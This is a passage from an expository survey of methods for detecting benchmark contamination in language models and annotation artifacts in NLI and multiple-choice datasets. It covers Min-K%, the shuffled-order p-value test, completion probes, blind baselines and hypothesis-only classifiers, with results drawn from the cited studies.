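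Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a dataset they built from Wikipedia pages about events. They used 394 pages from before 2017 as seen text and 394 from 2023 onward as unseen text. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing would give 0.5. Min-K% averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the average log-probability. Detection was easier with larger models and longer texts, so it is probably harder on benchmarks with items as short as an NLI hypothesis. The difference in dates also makes the 0.72 hard to trust, for reasons explained below.

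### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

A benchmark file lists its items in some order, and usually the order means nothing. Statisticians call such a list *exchangeable*: every order was equally likely when someone created the file. A model that never saw the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

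1. Join the items in their published order and compute the log-probability of the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items m times and compute the log-probability of each shuffled text.
3. Count the shuffles that are more probable than the published order, and call this number b.
4. Calculate p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

This is a valid p-value because, if the model is independent of the file, the published order is one more random order. It is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1 among the m + 1 log-probabilities, and its rank is b + 1. The chance of a rank of r or better is r/(m + 1), so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. The added 1 counts the published order itself. Without it, an evaluator who drew 99 shuffles and found none more probable would report p = 0 instead of the correct value, 0.01.

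The p-value from m shuffles can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into blocks of neighboring items and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. If the model hasn't seen the file, these differences should average zero, and a t-test checks whether their average is higher. This test can produce a small p-value with fewer shuffles if the published order is consistently more probable than the average shuffle, but its guarantee on false positives is only approximate.

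They tried both versions on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. With 10 copies of 1,000 MNLI items in the training data, the basic test gave p = 0.009, close to the lowest value it can produce, and the block version gave 2 × 10⁻¹¹. But the block version missed all three test sets inserted only once, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. In further runs with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four.

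The test can also miss items that leaked one at a time on separate web pages, even if each page appears many times in the training data. The log-probability of the whole file is the sum of each item's log-probability given the items before it. If the model memorized an item from its own page, that item's log-probability rises by roughly the same amount wherever it appears in the list, so the totals for the published and shuffled orders rise together and their difference stays near zero. The same happens if a developer splits the file into separate training examples and shuffles them. Braun notes that the test also misses paraphrased copies.

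The test can give false positives when a file's items are in a meaningful order. If the file numbers its items or groups similar ones together, any model will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues checked for this with models that could not have seen the benchmark, including BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files for such models, so Oren and colleagues excluded those files.

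They found little evidence of contamination in five public models. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the easier part of ARC, which is borderline given about 40 comparisons. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) ran the test on 14 models and four benchmarks with a cutoff of 0.05, and reports OLMo-7B as contaminated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With 56 comparisons, one would expect about three to fall below that cutoff by chance.

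*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used a stricter cutoff of 0.001 on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tested except the base version of Gemma. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. If its file groups questions by passage, their order is not exchangeable and the result could be a false positive. The clean result for base Gemma counts against that explanation, but a control like BioMedLM would test it more directly.

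### When predictable text looks like memory

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measures how often the completion probe flags problems that a model can't have memorized. Anand ran the probe on seven open-weight models from four families, using MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 60 control problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. All seven models were released before AIME 2026, but the 2025 problems could have been in the training data of three of them, so Anand also reports the 2026 results separately.

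The probe gave each model the first 40, 60 or 80% of a problem's words. The table shows the results at 60% for the larger model in each family (Olmo 3 has only one model), as percentages of the MATH-500 problems in each group.

| Model | Flagged by ROUGE-L | Flagged, at most 8 words left | Flagged, at least 25 words left | Flagged after comparison with other families | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
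| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6 | 31.5 | 5.5 | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

A short ending is much easier to guess than a long one. After the 60% cut, 36% of the MATH-500 problems have eight words or fewer left, and these problems account for between half and three quarters of each model's flags. An evaluator who reported only the first column would mostly be counting problems with short endings.

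On the AIME controls, exact match flagged nothing at 40% or 60%. At 80% it flagged 8.6% of the problems across all the models, and 6.2% on AIME 2026 alone. Many AIME problems end with a request such as "Find m+n", which can be all that is left to complete after an 80% cut. ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% of the controls at 60% and 13.1% at 80%. False positives may be more common on MATH-500, because its problems are usually shorter and leave fewer words to complete.

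Stock phrases accounted for just 21% of the flags, less than the 30% Anand had predicted. One such phrase, "Express your answer as a common fraction", occurs 6,519 times in the training corpus of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. To test this explanation, Anand compared each completion with the endings of other problems of similar length. If the model was only producing the benchmark's usual phrases, its completion should match those endings about as well as the true one. Most of the other flags seem to come from the individual problem, for example when its last words restate a quantity it has already defined.

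The better control is therefore to give the same problem to other models. Anand kept a flag only if the median ROUGE-L score of the models from other families was below 0.5. This halved the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and removed most of the flags for the others, as the table shows. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at 10 to 12% at all three cut points, so it probably memorized part of MATH-500. But if every family has memorized a problem, the comparison removes correct flags along with those caused by guessing. MATH-500 is widely copied, so a low rate after this correction doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated.

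A search of training data gives further reason to doubt the raw flags. Anand searched OLMo 2's corpus for a 15-word stretch from the middle of each problem and found matches for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. A search for 25-word stretches, which are very unlikely to match by chance, found matches for 77 of the 219 long enough. Most of the matches were in mathematical data rather than general web text. Olmo 3's developers removed known benchmark matches from the later stages of training but not from pretraining.

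If the probe's flags for Olmo 3 reflected memory, they should be more common among the problems in the web text. The probe flagged 1 of 28 such problems (4%), and 16 of the 163 (10%) that appeared in neither the web text nor the full OLMo 2 corpus. The counts are small, and OLMo 2's corpus is only a stand-in for Olmo 3's, but these results give no evidence that the probe flags problems more often when the model has seen them.

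### Detectors that never needed the model

Predictable text can make a completion probe unreliable, just as annotation artifacts can make an NLI benchmark unreliable. A model can finish a problem because the ending is easy to guess, much as it can label a hypothesis a contradiction because the hypothesis contains "not". To check for this, researchers use a counterpart to the partial-input baseline. They build a classifier that never queries the model and measure how much of the detector's success it can match.

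*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) evaluates blind methods, which use only an item's text, on eight datasets that researchers use to test membership inference detectors. Each dataset contains items that were in some model's training data and items that were not. The blind methods beat the best published detector on all eight.

WikiMIA is the clearest case. Its seen and unseen texts come from different years, so they mention different things. Das and colleagues allowed each method to mistake 5% of the unseen texts for seen ones. The best detector identified 43.2% of the seen texts, a rule that only looked for dates identified 52.3%, and a classifier based on which words appear identified 94.7%.

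Researchers who tried to remove such differences didn't fully succeed. One dataset compares papers posted in February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command for papers at a conference with a deadline that month. Another dataset consists of Project Gutenberg books published between 1850 and 1910. The site changed its standard preface after the first group of books was collected, so links that ended in ".htm" in that group ended in ".html" in the second. Using small differences like this, a blind method identified 55.1% of the seen books with 1% false positives, compared with 18.8% for the best detector.

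This undermines some claims about real models. Shi and colleagues used Min-K% to argue that GPT-3 had trained on a collection of copyrighted books. They chose the threshold using a dataset of books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and books first published in 2023. On that dataset, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.88, and the blind classifier had 0.91. GPT-3 may well have trained on the copyrighted books, but Min-K% could have been detecting the age of the writing.

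Das and colleagues show that these evaluations can't establish whether a detector measures memory. Fairer comparisons suggest that the signal is weak. Braun reproduces measurements that Liu and colleagues made on Oren's deliberately contaminated models, where the seen and unseen items come from the same benchmark. Min-K% did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.475 for a benchmark inserted once and 0.496 for one inserted twice.

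### Detectors on instruction-tuned models

Combining weak scores from many items might still work. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods that give a verdict on a whole dataset. They used 25 models, most of them instruction-tuned (further trained to follow requests). The verdicts were correct in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

The first method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the likelihood scores of a suspect set with those of a set the model has never seen. It worked well on parts of the Pile, where the two sets were random samples of the same text. It did worse on OLMo 2, whose training data included the training split of GSM8K but not MMLU or DROP, a reading benchmark. When Zarzecki and colleagues compared each benchmark's training split with its test split, the method correctly flagged GSM8K but also flagged MMLU and DROP, for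 all three model sizes. They suggest that it detected differences in style or difficulty between the splits. It got 12 of 18 verdicts right on these benchmarks, fewer than the 15 that always answering "not trained on" would have got.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces unseen text with text generated by another model. A benchmark has too little text to train that generator well, and the synthetic text reads differently from the original. On one sample of web text, a classifier with no access to the audited model could tell real from synthetic passages with an AUC of 0.88. Adding the audited model's scores raised the AUC only to 0.90.

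The third method, CoDeC, puts another item from the benchmark in front of each test item and checks whether the model then gives the test item a higher probability. The added item usually raises the probability if the benchmark is new to the model, and raises it less or even lowers it if the model has trained on the benchmark. CoDeC could roughly separate pretraining sources from benchmarks that the model had never trained on, but it gave similar scores to a benchmark's training and test splits, which are the most important to tell apart when checking for contamination.

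### Using an exchangeable twin

Braun's *Excess Separability*, from August 2026, makes the blind baseline a condition for running the test at all. The evaluator needs a second set of items, absent from the training data, that nobody could tell apart from the benchmark by reading the text. Braun describes three ways to get such a twin:

- Withhold a random half of the items before training. This is the only exact method, but it requires control over the training data.
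- Commission new items to match the old ones, as with GSM1k and GSM8K.
- Use a held-out part of the same corpus, as with the Pile's validation split.

The evaluator then trains a classifier on the text alone. In Braun's tests, the classifier was right about 86% of the time on WikiMIA, so the protocol gives no verdict there. On two parts of the Pile it was right 49 to 52% of the time, close to chance, so those comparisons could go ahead.

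Braun's own detector looks for memorization in the model's internal activations, and the results so far are negative. The clearest test used two of Oren's contaminated models, one trained on 7 copies of a random part of PIQA's test file and the other on 50 copies of the same part. One of four comparisons gave p = 0.0075, but it was for the model trained on 7 copies, not 50. That p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the baseline. Most existing benchmarks don't have a twin, and having one doesn't make a weak detector stronger. Braun recommends that benchmark authors create a twin by setting aside a random portion of their items before release, which takes little effort at that stage but can't be done later.

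### Why a negative result is weak evidence

Further training may remove the signs of contamination without removing its benefit. Developers made the R1-Distill models in Anand's study by training Qwen2.5-Math models on the output of a stronger model. Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly from the first 60% of each problem. The distilled version reproduced 2.6%. Anand calls this consistent with a missed case of contamination but doesn't claim it as proof, since nobody has shown that the distilled model still scores higher because of what its predecessor memorized.

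Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that reinforcement learning after a leak weakens the signals detectors rely on, while scores stay inflated. They also trained finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. Scores rose, and most detectors did little better than guessing. Most leading models now go through reinforcement learning and reason before they answer, so a negative result on one of them is weaker evidence against contamination than it would be on a base model.

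Developers can overlook a leak in their own model too. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had entered the training data of the model Soofi S. The model's score on the hardest part of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, with no jump when the contaminated data was introduced. Its scores on other benchmarks improved by similar amounts. The developers learned of the leak only after outsiders inspected the published data.

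For these reasons, evaluators should not use the probes to certify that a model is clean. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* came close to this when it used Min-K%, the order test and the masked-option probe to select uncontaminated pairs of model and benchmark for its experiments. A pair that passes all three is less likely to have heavy, verbatim contamination, but a benchmark that leaked once or in paraphrase could easily pass too.

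### A short protocol

For a completion probe, the following steps are based mainly on Anand's recommendations, with Braun's check on the controls:

1. Choose control items that the model can't have seen, with a style and length close to the benchmark's. Train a classifier on the text alone, and look for better controls if it can tell the two sets apart.
2. Give the model at most 60% of each item, and require at least 15 words in the remainder. On MATH-500, a 60% cut leaves only 160 of the 500 problems long enough, so a 40% cut may be better. If most items are too short, as NLI hypotheses are, report the flags separately for each length of remainder.
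3. Use exact match as the main score.
4. Give the same items to models from other families, and report how many flags survive the comparison.
5. Report the false-positive rate on the controls beside the flag rate, with the number of items in each. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 60%, exact match flagged 44 of 500 MATH-500 problems and none of the 60 controls. With so few controls, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%, so the 8.8% on MATH-500 needs more controls behind it.
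6. If nothing stands out, write that the probe detected no memorization, and state the smallest number of copies it is known to detect.

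## Training a classifier on part of the input

A partial-input baseline requires only the benchmark and a separate classifier, so an evaluator can use it to look for annotation artifacts without running the suspect model.

### Running the baseline

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) gives the first four of these steps:

1. Decide which part to withhold. This is the premise in NLI, the passage or the question in reading comprehension, and the question in a multiple-choice test.
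2. Remove that part from every item in the training split and the test split.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on what is left of the training split.
4. Score it on what is left of the test split.
5. Compare the score with the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, and calculate a confidence interval.

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighboring words in a text, on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it labeled 53.9% correctly in the genres it was trained on and 52.3% in new ones, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

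*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that SNLI has 9,824 test items with an agreed label. The standard error of the 67.0% accuracy is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 9,824), or about 0.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval is 66.1 to 67.9%. The interval matters more for small benchmarks. With 200 test items, an accuracy of 40% would have an interval of about 33 to 47%. That range includes the majority-class rate, so the accuracy would not be good evidence of a cue.

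### Why the classifier should be small and untrained

If a large pretrained model does well without the premise, the cause could be contamination, because the model might have seen the test items on the web. FastText, by contrast, is trained only on the training split, so it can beat the majority class on the test split only through regularities that the two splits share.

The exception is an item that occurs in both splits. A short hypothesis like "The man is asleep" could easily appear in both, and the classifier could then memorize its label. To rule this out, the evaluator deletes training items that come from the same source as a test item, such as the same photo caption, and then those in which the part of the input the classifier sees is nearly identical to a test item's. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) takes both steps with a collection of patents, removing training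 documents from the same patent family as a test document and then looking for near-duplicates with TF–IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. The evaluator should report the baseline before and after this cleaning, because some of the lost accuracy may have come from a real artifact, such as many workers writing "Nobody is outside" as a contradiction.

Pretraining adds only a few points to the accuracy of a classifier trained on SNLI without the premise. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, BERT, an early pretrained language model, reached 70.1%. The extra accuracy may come from a better grasp of language, but memorization is harder to rule out with a pretrained classifier.

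Poor training is a bigger problem, because it hides cues. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports 69.4% accuracy for an ELECTRA-small model trained on SNLI's hypotheses. Mathew trained the same model for the same task and gives its accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. An evaluator who relied on either of Mathew's figures would underestimate SNLI's cues, so it is worth trying several classifiers and reporting the best result.

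### Ten datasets, four without a gain

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the baseline on ten NLI datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their classifier was a neural network that started from pretrained word vectors, which encode how words are used but don't store whole test items. The table gives accuracy in percent. All figures are for the test split except MNLI's, because its test labels are private.

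| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Approximate size | Majority class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote one for each label | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | People wrote one for each label | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Templates | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Automatic word substitution | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
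| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | Rule-based edits of other sentences | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | An adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | A pronoun replaced by a noun | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The gains are largest where people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. On the last four datasets, the classifier was only as accurate as always predicting the majority class. They are also the smallest datasets, so the classifier may have had too few examples to learn from. To check, one could train it on only a few thousand SNLI items and see whether it still beats the majority class.

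There is separate evidence that the cues in MPE are weaker than those in SNLI. Most of MPE's strongest cue words appear with one label only 50 to 67% of the time, while all of SNLI's strongest cue words do so more than 80% of the time. Both datasets use captions from the same photo collection, but MPE's makers simplified existing captions and had people label the pairs afterwards.

A low score from a small classifier and a high score from a capable model can both mislead, as DPR shows. One premise is "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaces "they" with either "dogs" or "people". A person could tell which version is right without the premise, but the classifier scored no better than chance. A capable language model could do well on DPR's hypotheses alone by working out what the pronoun meant, which is the intended task.

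On SPR, the baseline beat 80.6%, the best published result for models given the whole item. Many SPR hypotheses state that something was sentient, and the baseline correctly accepted this for "Experts" and rejected it for "The campaign". Poliak and colleagues treat such knowledge about the world as a different kind of bias from a give-away word. On FN+, the likely cue was bad grammar. Its makers replaced words automatically, which produced hypotheses like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 50 non-entailed and 50 entailed hypotheses that the baseline had labeled correctly, and 20% of the non-entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 88% of the entailed ones. An evaluator has to read items this way before calling a high baseline score an artifact.

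### Measuring one cue

The simplest measure of a cue is the share of hypotheses containing a word that have a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In Poliak and colleagues' counts for SNLI, "sleeping" occurs 108 times, about 95 of them in contradictions, so p(contradiction | "sleeping") is about 95/108, or 0.88. "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues use pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between p(label | word) and the label's overall share. For "sleeping", that is log₂(0.88/0.33), or about 1.4 bits. A word unrelated to the label would score zero.

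Rare words can score highly by chance. "Opposing" occurs five times, always in entailments, so it scores a perfect 1.0. Even if labels were assigned at random, about one in 81 words used five times would have the same label every time, and a large dataset has thousands of rare words. Gururangan and colleagues deal with this by adding 100 to each word's raw count for each of the three labels. "Opposing" then scores 105/305, or 0.34, which is close to the base rate, while "sleeping" scores 195/408, or 0.48, which is still well above it.

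Even a strong cue contributes little by itself. In the third of SNLI's training data that Proebsting and Poliak used, "sleeping" occurs in 1,747 of 133,629 hypotheses, and 84% of those are contradictions. A classifier that knew only this cue would gain about 0.7 points over guessing. The 67% baseline comes from many such habits:

- Entailed hypotheses have general words like "instrument", where the premise might have "guitar".
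- Neutral ones add details that the premise doesn't settle, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite".
- Contradictions mention sleeping because it rules out almost any activity in a photo, and cats, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

Phrases can be stronger cues than single words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) counted patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps, and kept those that occurred in at least 50 training items. "Outdoors" alone goes with entailment 78.8% of the time, rising to 95.9% when it ends the sentence and "A" comes three words before it. A classifier given only single-word cues scored 60.2% on SNLI, and one given the longer patterns scored 64.4%.

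### Splitting the test set into easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues also used the baseline, a fastText classifier, to sort the test items. They called the items it labeled correctly Easy and the rest Hard. They then tested three NLI models that were given the whole item. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7% on its Hard items. On MNLI, it scored 87.6% on Easy items and 64.1% on Hard items.

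Some items are Easy only by luck. Suppose fastText correctly labels every item that has a usable cue and guesses among three labels on the rest. An accuracy of 67% then means that about half the items have such a cue, and the other 17% are lucky guesses, a third of the remaining 50%. Real cues are less clear-cut than this, but the 67% still includes lucky guesses, so it is not the share of SNLI that cues can solve.

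Gururangan and colleagues concluded from the gap that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap doesn't establish that, since the Easy items may be easier for legitimate reasons. The Hard scores are also evidence against the stronger claim that the models relied only on artifacts. The cues that fastText learned led to the wrong answer on those items, so a model that followed only those cues would have scored close to zero.

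Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids the problem of difficulty. They defined easy items as those in which every strong pattern points to the correct label, and hard items as those in which every strong pattern points to a wrong one. They then trained the InferSent model twice, each time on about 44% of SNLI's training data, once using a random sample and once using only items without strong patterns. Both training sets had the same number of items with each label.

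| Training data | Easy items (%) | Hard items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 96.9 | 56.0 |
| Items without strong patterns | 86.4 | 61.5 |

Both versions were tested on the same items, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. InferSent had been using the cues, which raised its score by about 10 points on the easy items and lowered it by about 5 on the hard ones. InferSent is a weak model by current standards, and stronger models may depend on the cues less. In the same study, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, got 75.8% on the hard items after training on all of SNLI, compared with InferSent's 58.9%.

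### Text written by language models

Benchmark authors now often use language models to write items, and this can make artifacts worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three language models write versions of SNLI, then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on them. They used Naive Bayes, which counts single words and has no pretraining, and BERT. They tested each classifier on 6,525 hypotheses from the same writer as its training data.

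| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes (%) | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 64 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 96 |

With 6,525 items, the 95% interval around each figure is at most about 1.2 points either way, so the differences are not noise. Using only ten words, Naive Bayes passed 60% accuracy on each model's text but barely beat the majority class on SNLI. The models' text was far more repetitive than the text people wrote. Llama 2 used "Someone" in 4,092 hypotheses, almost all of them neutral, and the word appears in the sample neutral answer in its instructions.

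Checking the labels would not have revealed this problem. Proebsting and Poliak labeled 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but they were also the easiest to predict from the hypothesis alone. All three models are old, and newer ones may write with more variety, but a benchmark author can check by running the hypothesis-only baseline before release.

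Another kind of artifact arises when people write the correct answers and a model writes the wrong ones. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations. On HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers, the classifier separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.973. The correct answers average 2.3 words and the made-up ones 11.2. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same artifact in the 10,000 of its 14,900 test items that it took from HaluEval QA.

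On MedHallu, a medical benchmark built in a similar way, the AUC was 0.821. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.710, so shortening the wrong answers would not have removed the whole artifact.

### Benchmarks without a training split

Many recent benchmarks have only a test set. For these, the evaluator can use cross-validation, which divides the test set into, say, five parts called folds. The classifier trains on four folds and predicts the labels of the fifth, and the evaluator repeats this until every fold has been held out once. Each item then has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. The evaluator can also use these predictions to sort the items into easy and hard.

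Namjoo and colleagues trained such a classifier on the current version of TruthfulQA, which pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. They kept both answers to a question in the same fold. Using six features, the classifier reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the number of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Some of this signal comes from the subject matter rather than from how the answers happened to be written, because the questions are about common misconceptions and the true answer is often a denial.

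A classifier using the same six features reached an AUC of only 0.591 on SNLI, where word-based classifiers find strong cues. An evaluator who used only these features would think SNLI has far fewer artifacts than it does.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend cross-validation as a routine check before release. The benchmarks they test ask questions about images or videos, which they withhold from the classifier. Their main classifier is a pretrained language model, Qwen2-7B, so they subtract its score before any training on the benchmark from its score afterward. The earlier score already reflects background knowledge and any memorized answers, so the difference should mostly reflect patterns the model learned from the other folds.

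On VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos of rooms, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". On MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects, training lowered the score by 0.7 points, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the picture. Brown and colleagues attribute this success mostly to knowledge from pretraining. Memorization of test items would also fit these results, since neither explanation requires a pattern that a model could learn from other MMMU questions.

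The subtraction isn't exact, because training also teaches the model how to format its answers. On CV-Bench, another image benchmark, the untrained model often replied with a word when the test required a letter. Brown and colleagues gave those replies the credit expected from a random guess and found a gain of 13.1 points. The gain would have been 18.4 points if they had marked those replies wrong.

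Related items in different folds inflate a classifier's score, as duplicates across splits do. VSI-Bench has several questions about each room. Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple classifier with no pretraining, which scored 43.0 with random folds and 38.8 when all questions about a room were in the same fold. Always giving the most frequent answer for each type of question scores 34.0, so nearly half of the random forest's apparent gain over that baseline came from having questions about the same room in different folds.

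Prompting a model is not a substitute for training one on part of the input, because a model that is only prompted has had no chance to learn the dataset's cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two prompted models had F1 scores of 21 to 29% without the premise. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts because random guessing would score 33.3%. But the models may have reasonably answered "neutral" to most hypotheses that came without a premise. If the F1 scores are averages over three equally common labels, always answering "neutral" would score about 17%. The low scores are therefore weak evidence for or against artifacts.

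### A low baseline does not show that a dataset is clean

Even a well-trained baseline can miss a cue that depends on both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues constructed a version of SNLI to demonstrate this. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the pair of code words gave the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
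|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine pairs are equally common, a hypothesis-only classifier can't use B to predict the label, nor can a premise-only classifier use A. A model that sees both A and B can look up the label without understanding either sentence.

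In SNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of the premise's words is a natural cue of this kind. As noted above, 8.8% of entailments and 0.2% of other items have such hypotheses, so if the labels are equally common, about 96% of these hypotheses are entailments. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this cue because it isn't given the premise.

Feng and colleagues also gave their BERT classifier the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. For example, given "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", the classifier correctly chose contradiction. In similar training items, children near a camera were usually smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. Whether it is useless is debatable, since people tend to smile for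 photographs, but the task is supposed to require far more of the premise than one noun.

### A high baseline does not show that models ignore the rest

The classifier in a partial-input baseline can only use cues in the part it is given, while a model trained on whole items could rely on those same cues or use the rest of the item as well. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested which of these happens. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI, once with only the hypotheses and once with whole items, and got accuracies of 70% and 91%. They then rewrote the premises of 300 test items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labeled correctly, changing the correct label of each item.

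In one item, the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the edited premise, the girl sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is entailed. A model given only the hypothesis must give the same answer for both premises.

The full-input model got about 73% of the edited items right, so it was clearly using the premise. Its accuracy was between 76 and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when a neutral item became an entailment. There were just 50 items of each kind, and the edited items may have been harder, but the model may still have been following cues for "neutral" in some of them.

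Other models do neglect the premise. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the premise with one from a randomly chosen item, which should turn an entailment or contradiction into a neutral item, and counted how often models changed their answers. Models trained on MNLI did so only 47 to 82% of the time. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, did so at least 97% of the time, even though classifiers that saw only part of each item also scored far above the majority class on that benchmark. A partial-input classifier's score was therefore a poor guide to how models used the whole item.

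A random premise rarely shares many words with the hypothesis, so a model that relies on word overlap can still do well on this test. The test also doesn't work for SNLI. Many of its captions describe similar people, so a hypothesis and its random premise were actually neutral only 70% of the time.

Poor results on this test don't identify the cause either. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the MNLI items with no examples in its prompt, and on 62% with nine. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may have memorized MNLI's labels during training. A model that reacted to cues in the hypothesis would also keep its old answer, so the evaluator would need the tests for cue use that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) lists, which use either new items that break the cue or items by annotators whose writing was not in the training data.

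## Giving a language model the answer choices without the question

A choices-only prompt is a partial-input test run on the model suspected of contamination. The evaluator shows the model only the answer options from a multiple-choice question and asks for the letter of the correct one. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%. A higher score has more possible causes for a pretrained model than for a small classifier trained on the options, because the pretrained model can also use what it learned before the test.

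Two items from ARC illustrate these causes. One has the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, and the answer is trees. A model could use the cue that "trees" is the odd one out, recall the item from a web page, or infer that the question is probably about renewable resources and answer that. The other item asks how a skin cell from a mouse is similar to an amoeba. Its options are that both need energy, have cell walls, move with pseudopodia or consume carbon dioxide. All living things need energy, so a model that knows some biology can choose the first option without the question.

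Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, were the first to try to separate these explanations. They gave choices-only prompts to four models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, with 5 to 25 solved examples in each prompt. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The largest gain in accuracy was 0.33, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, for a score of 0.585.

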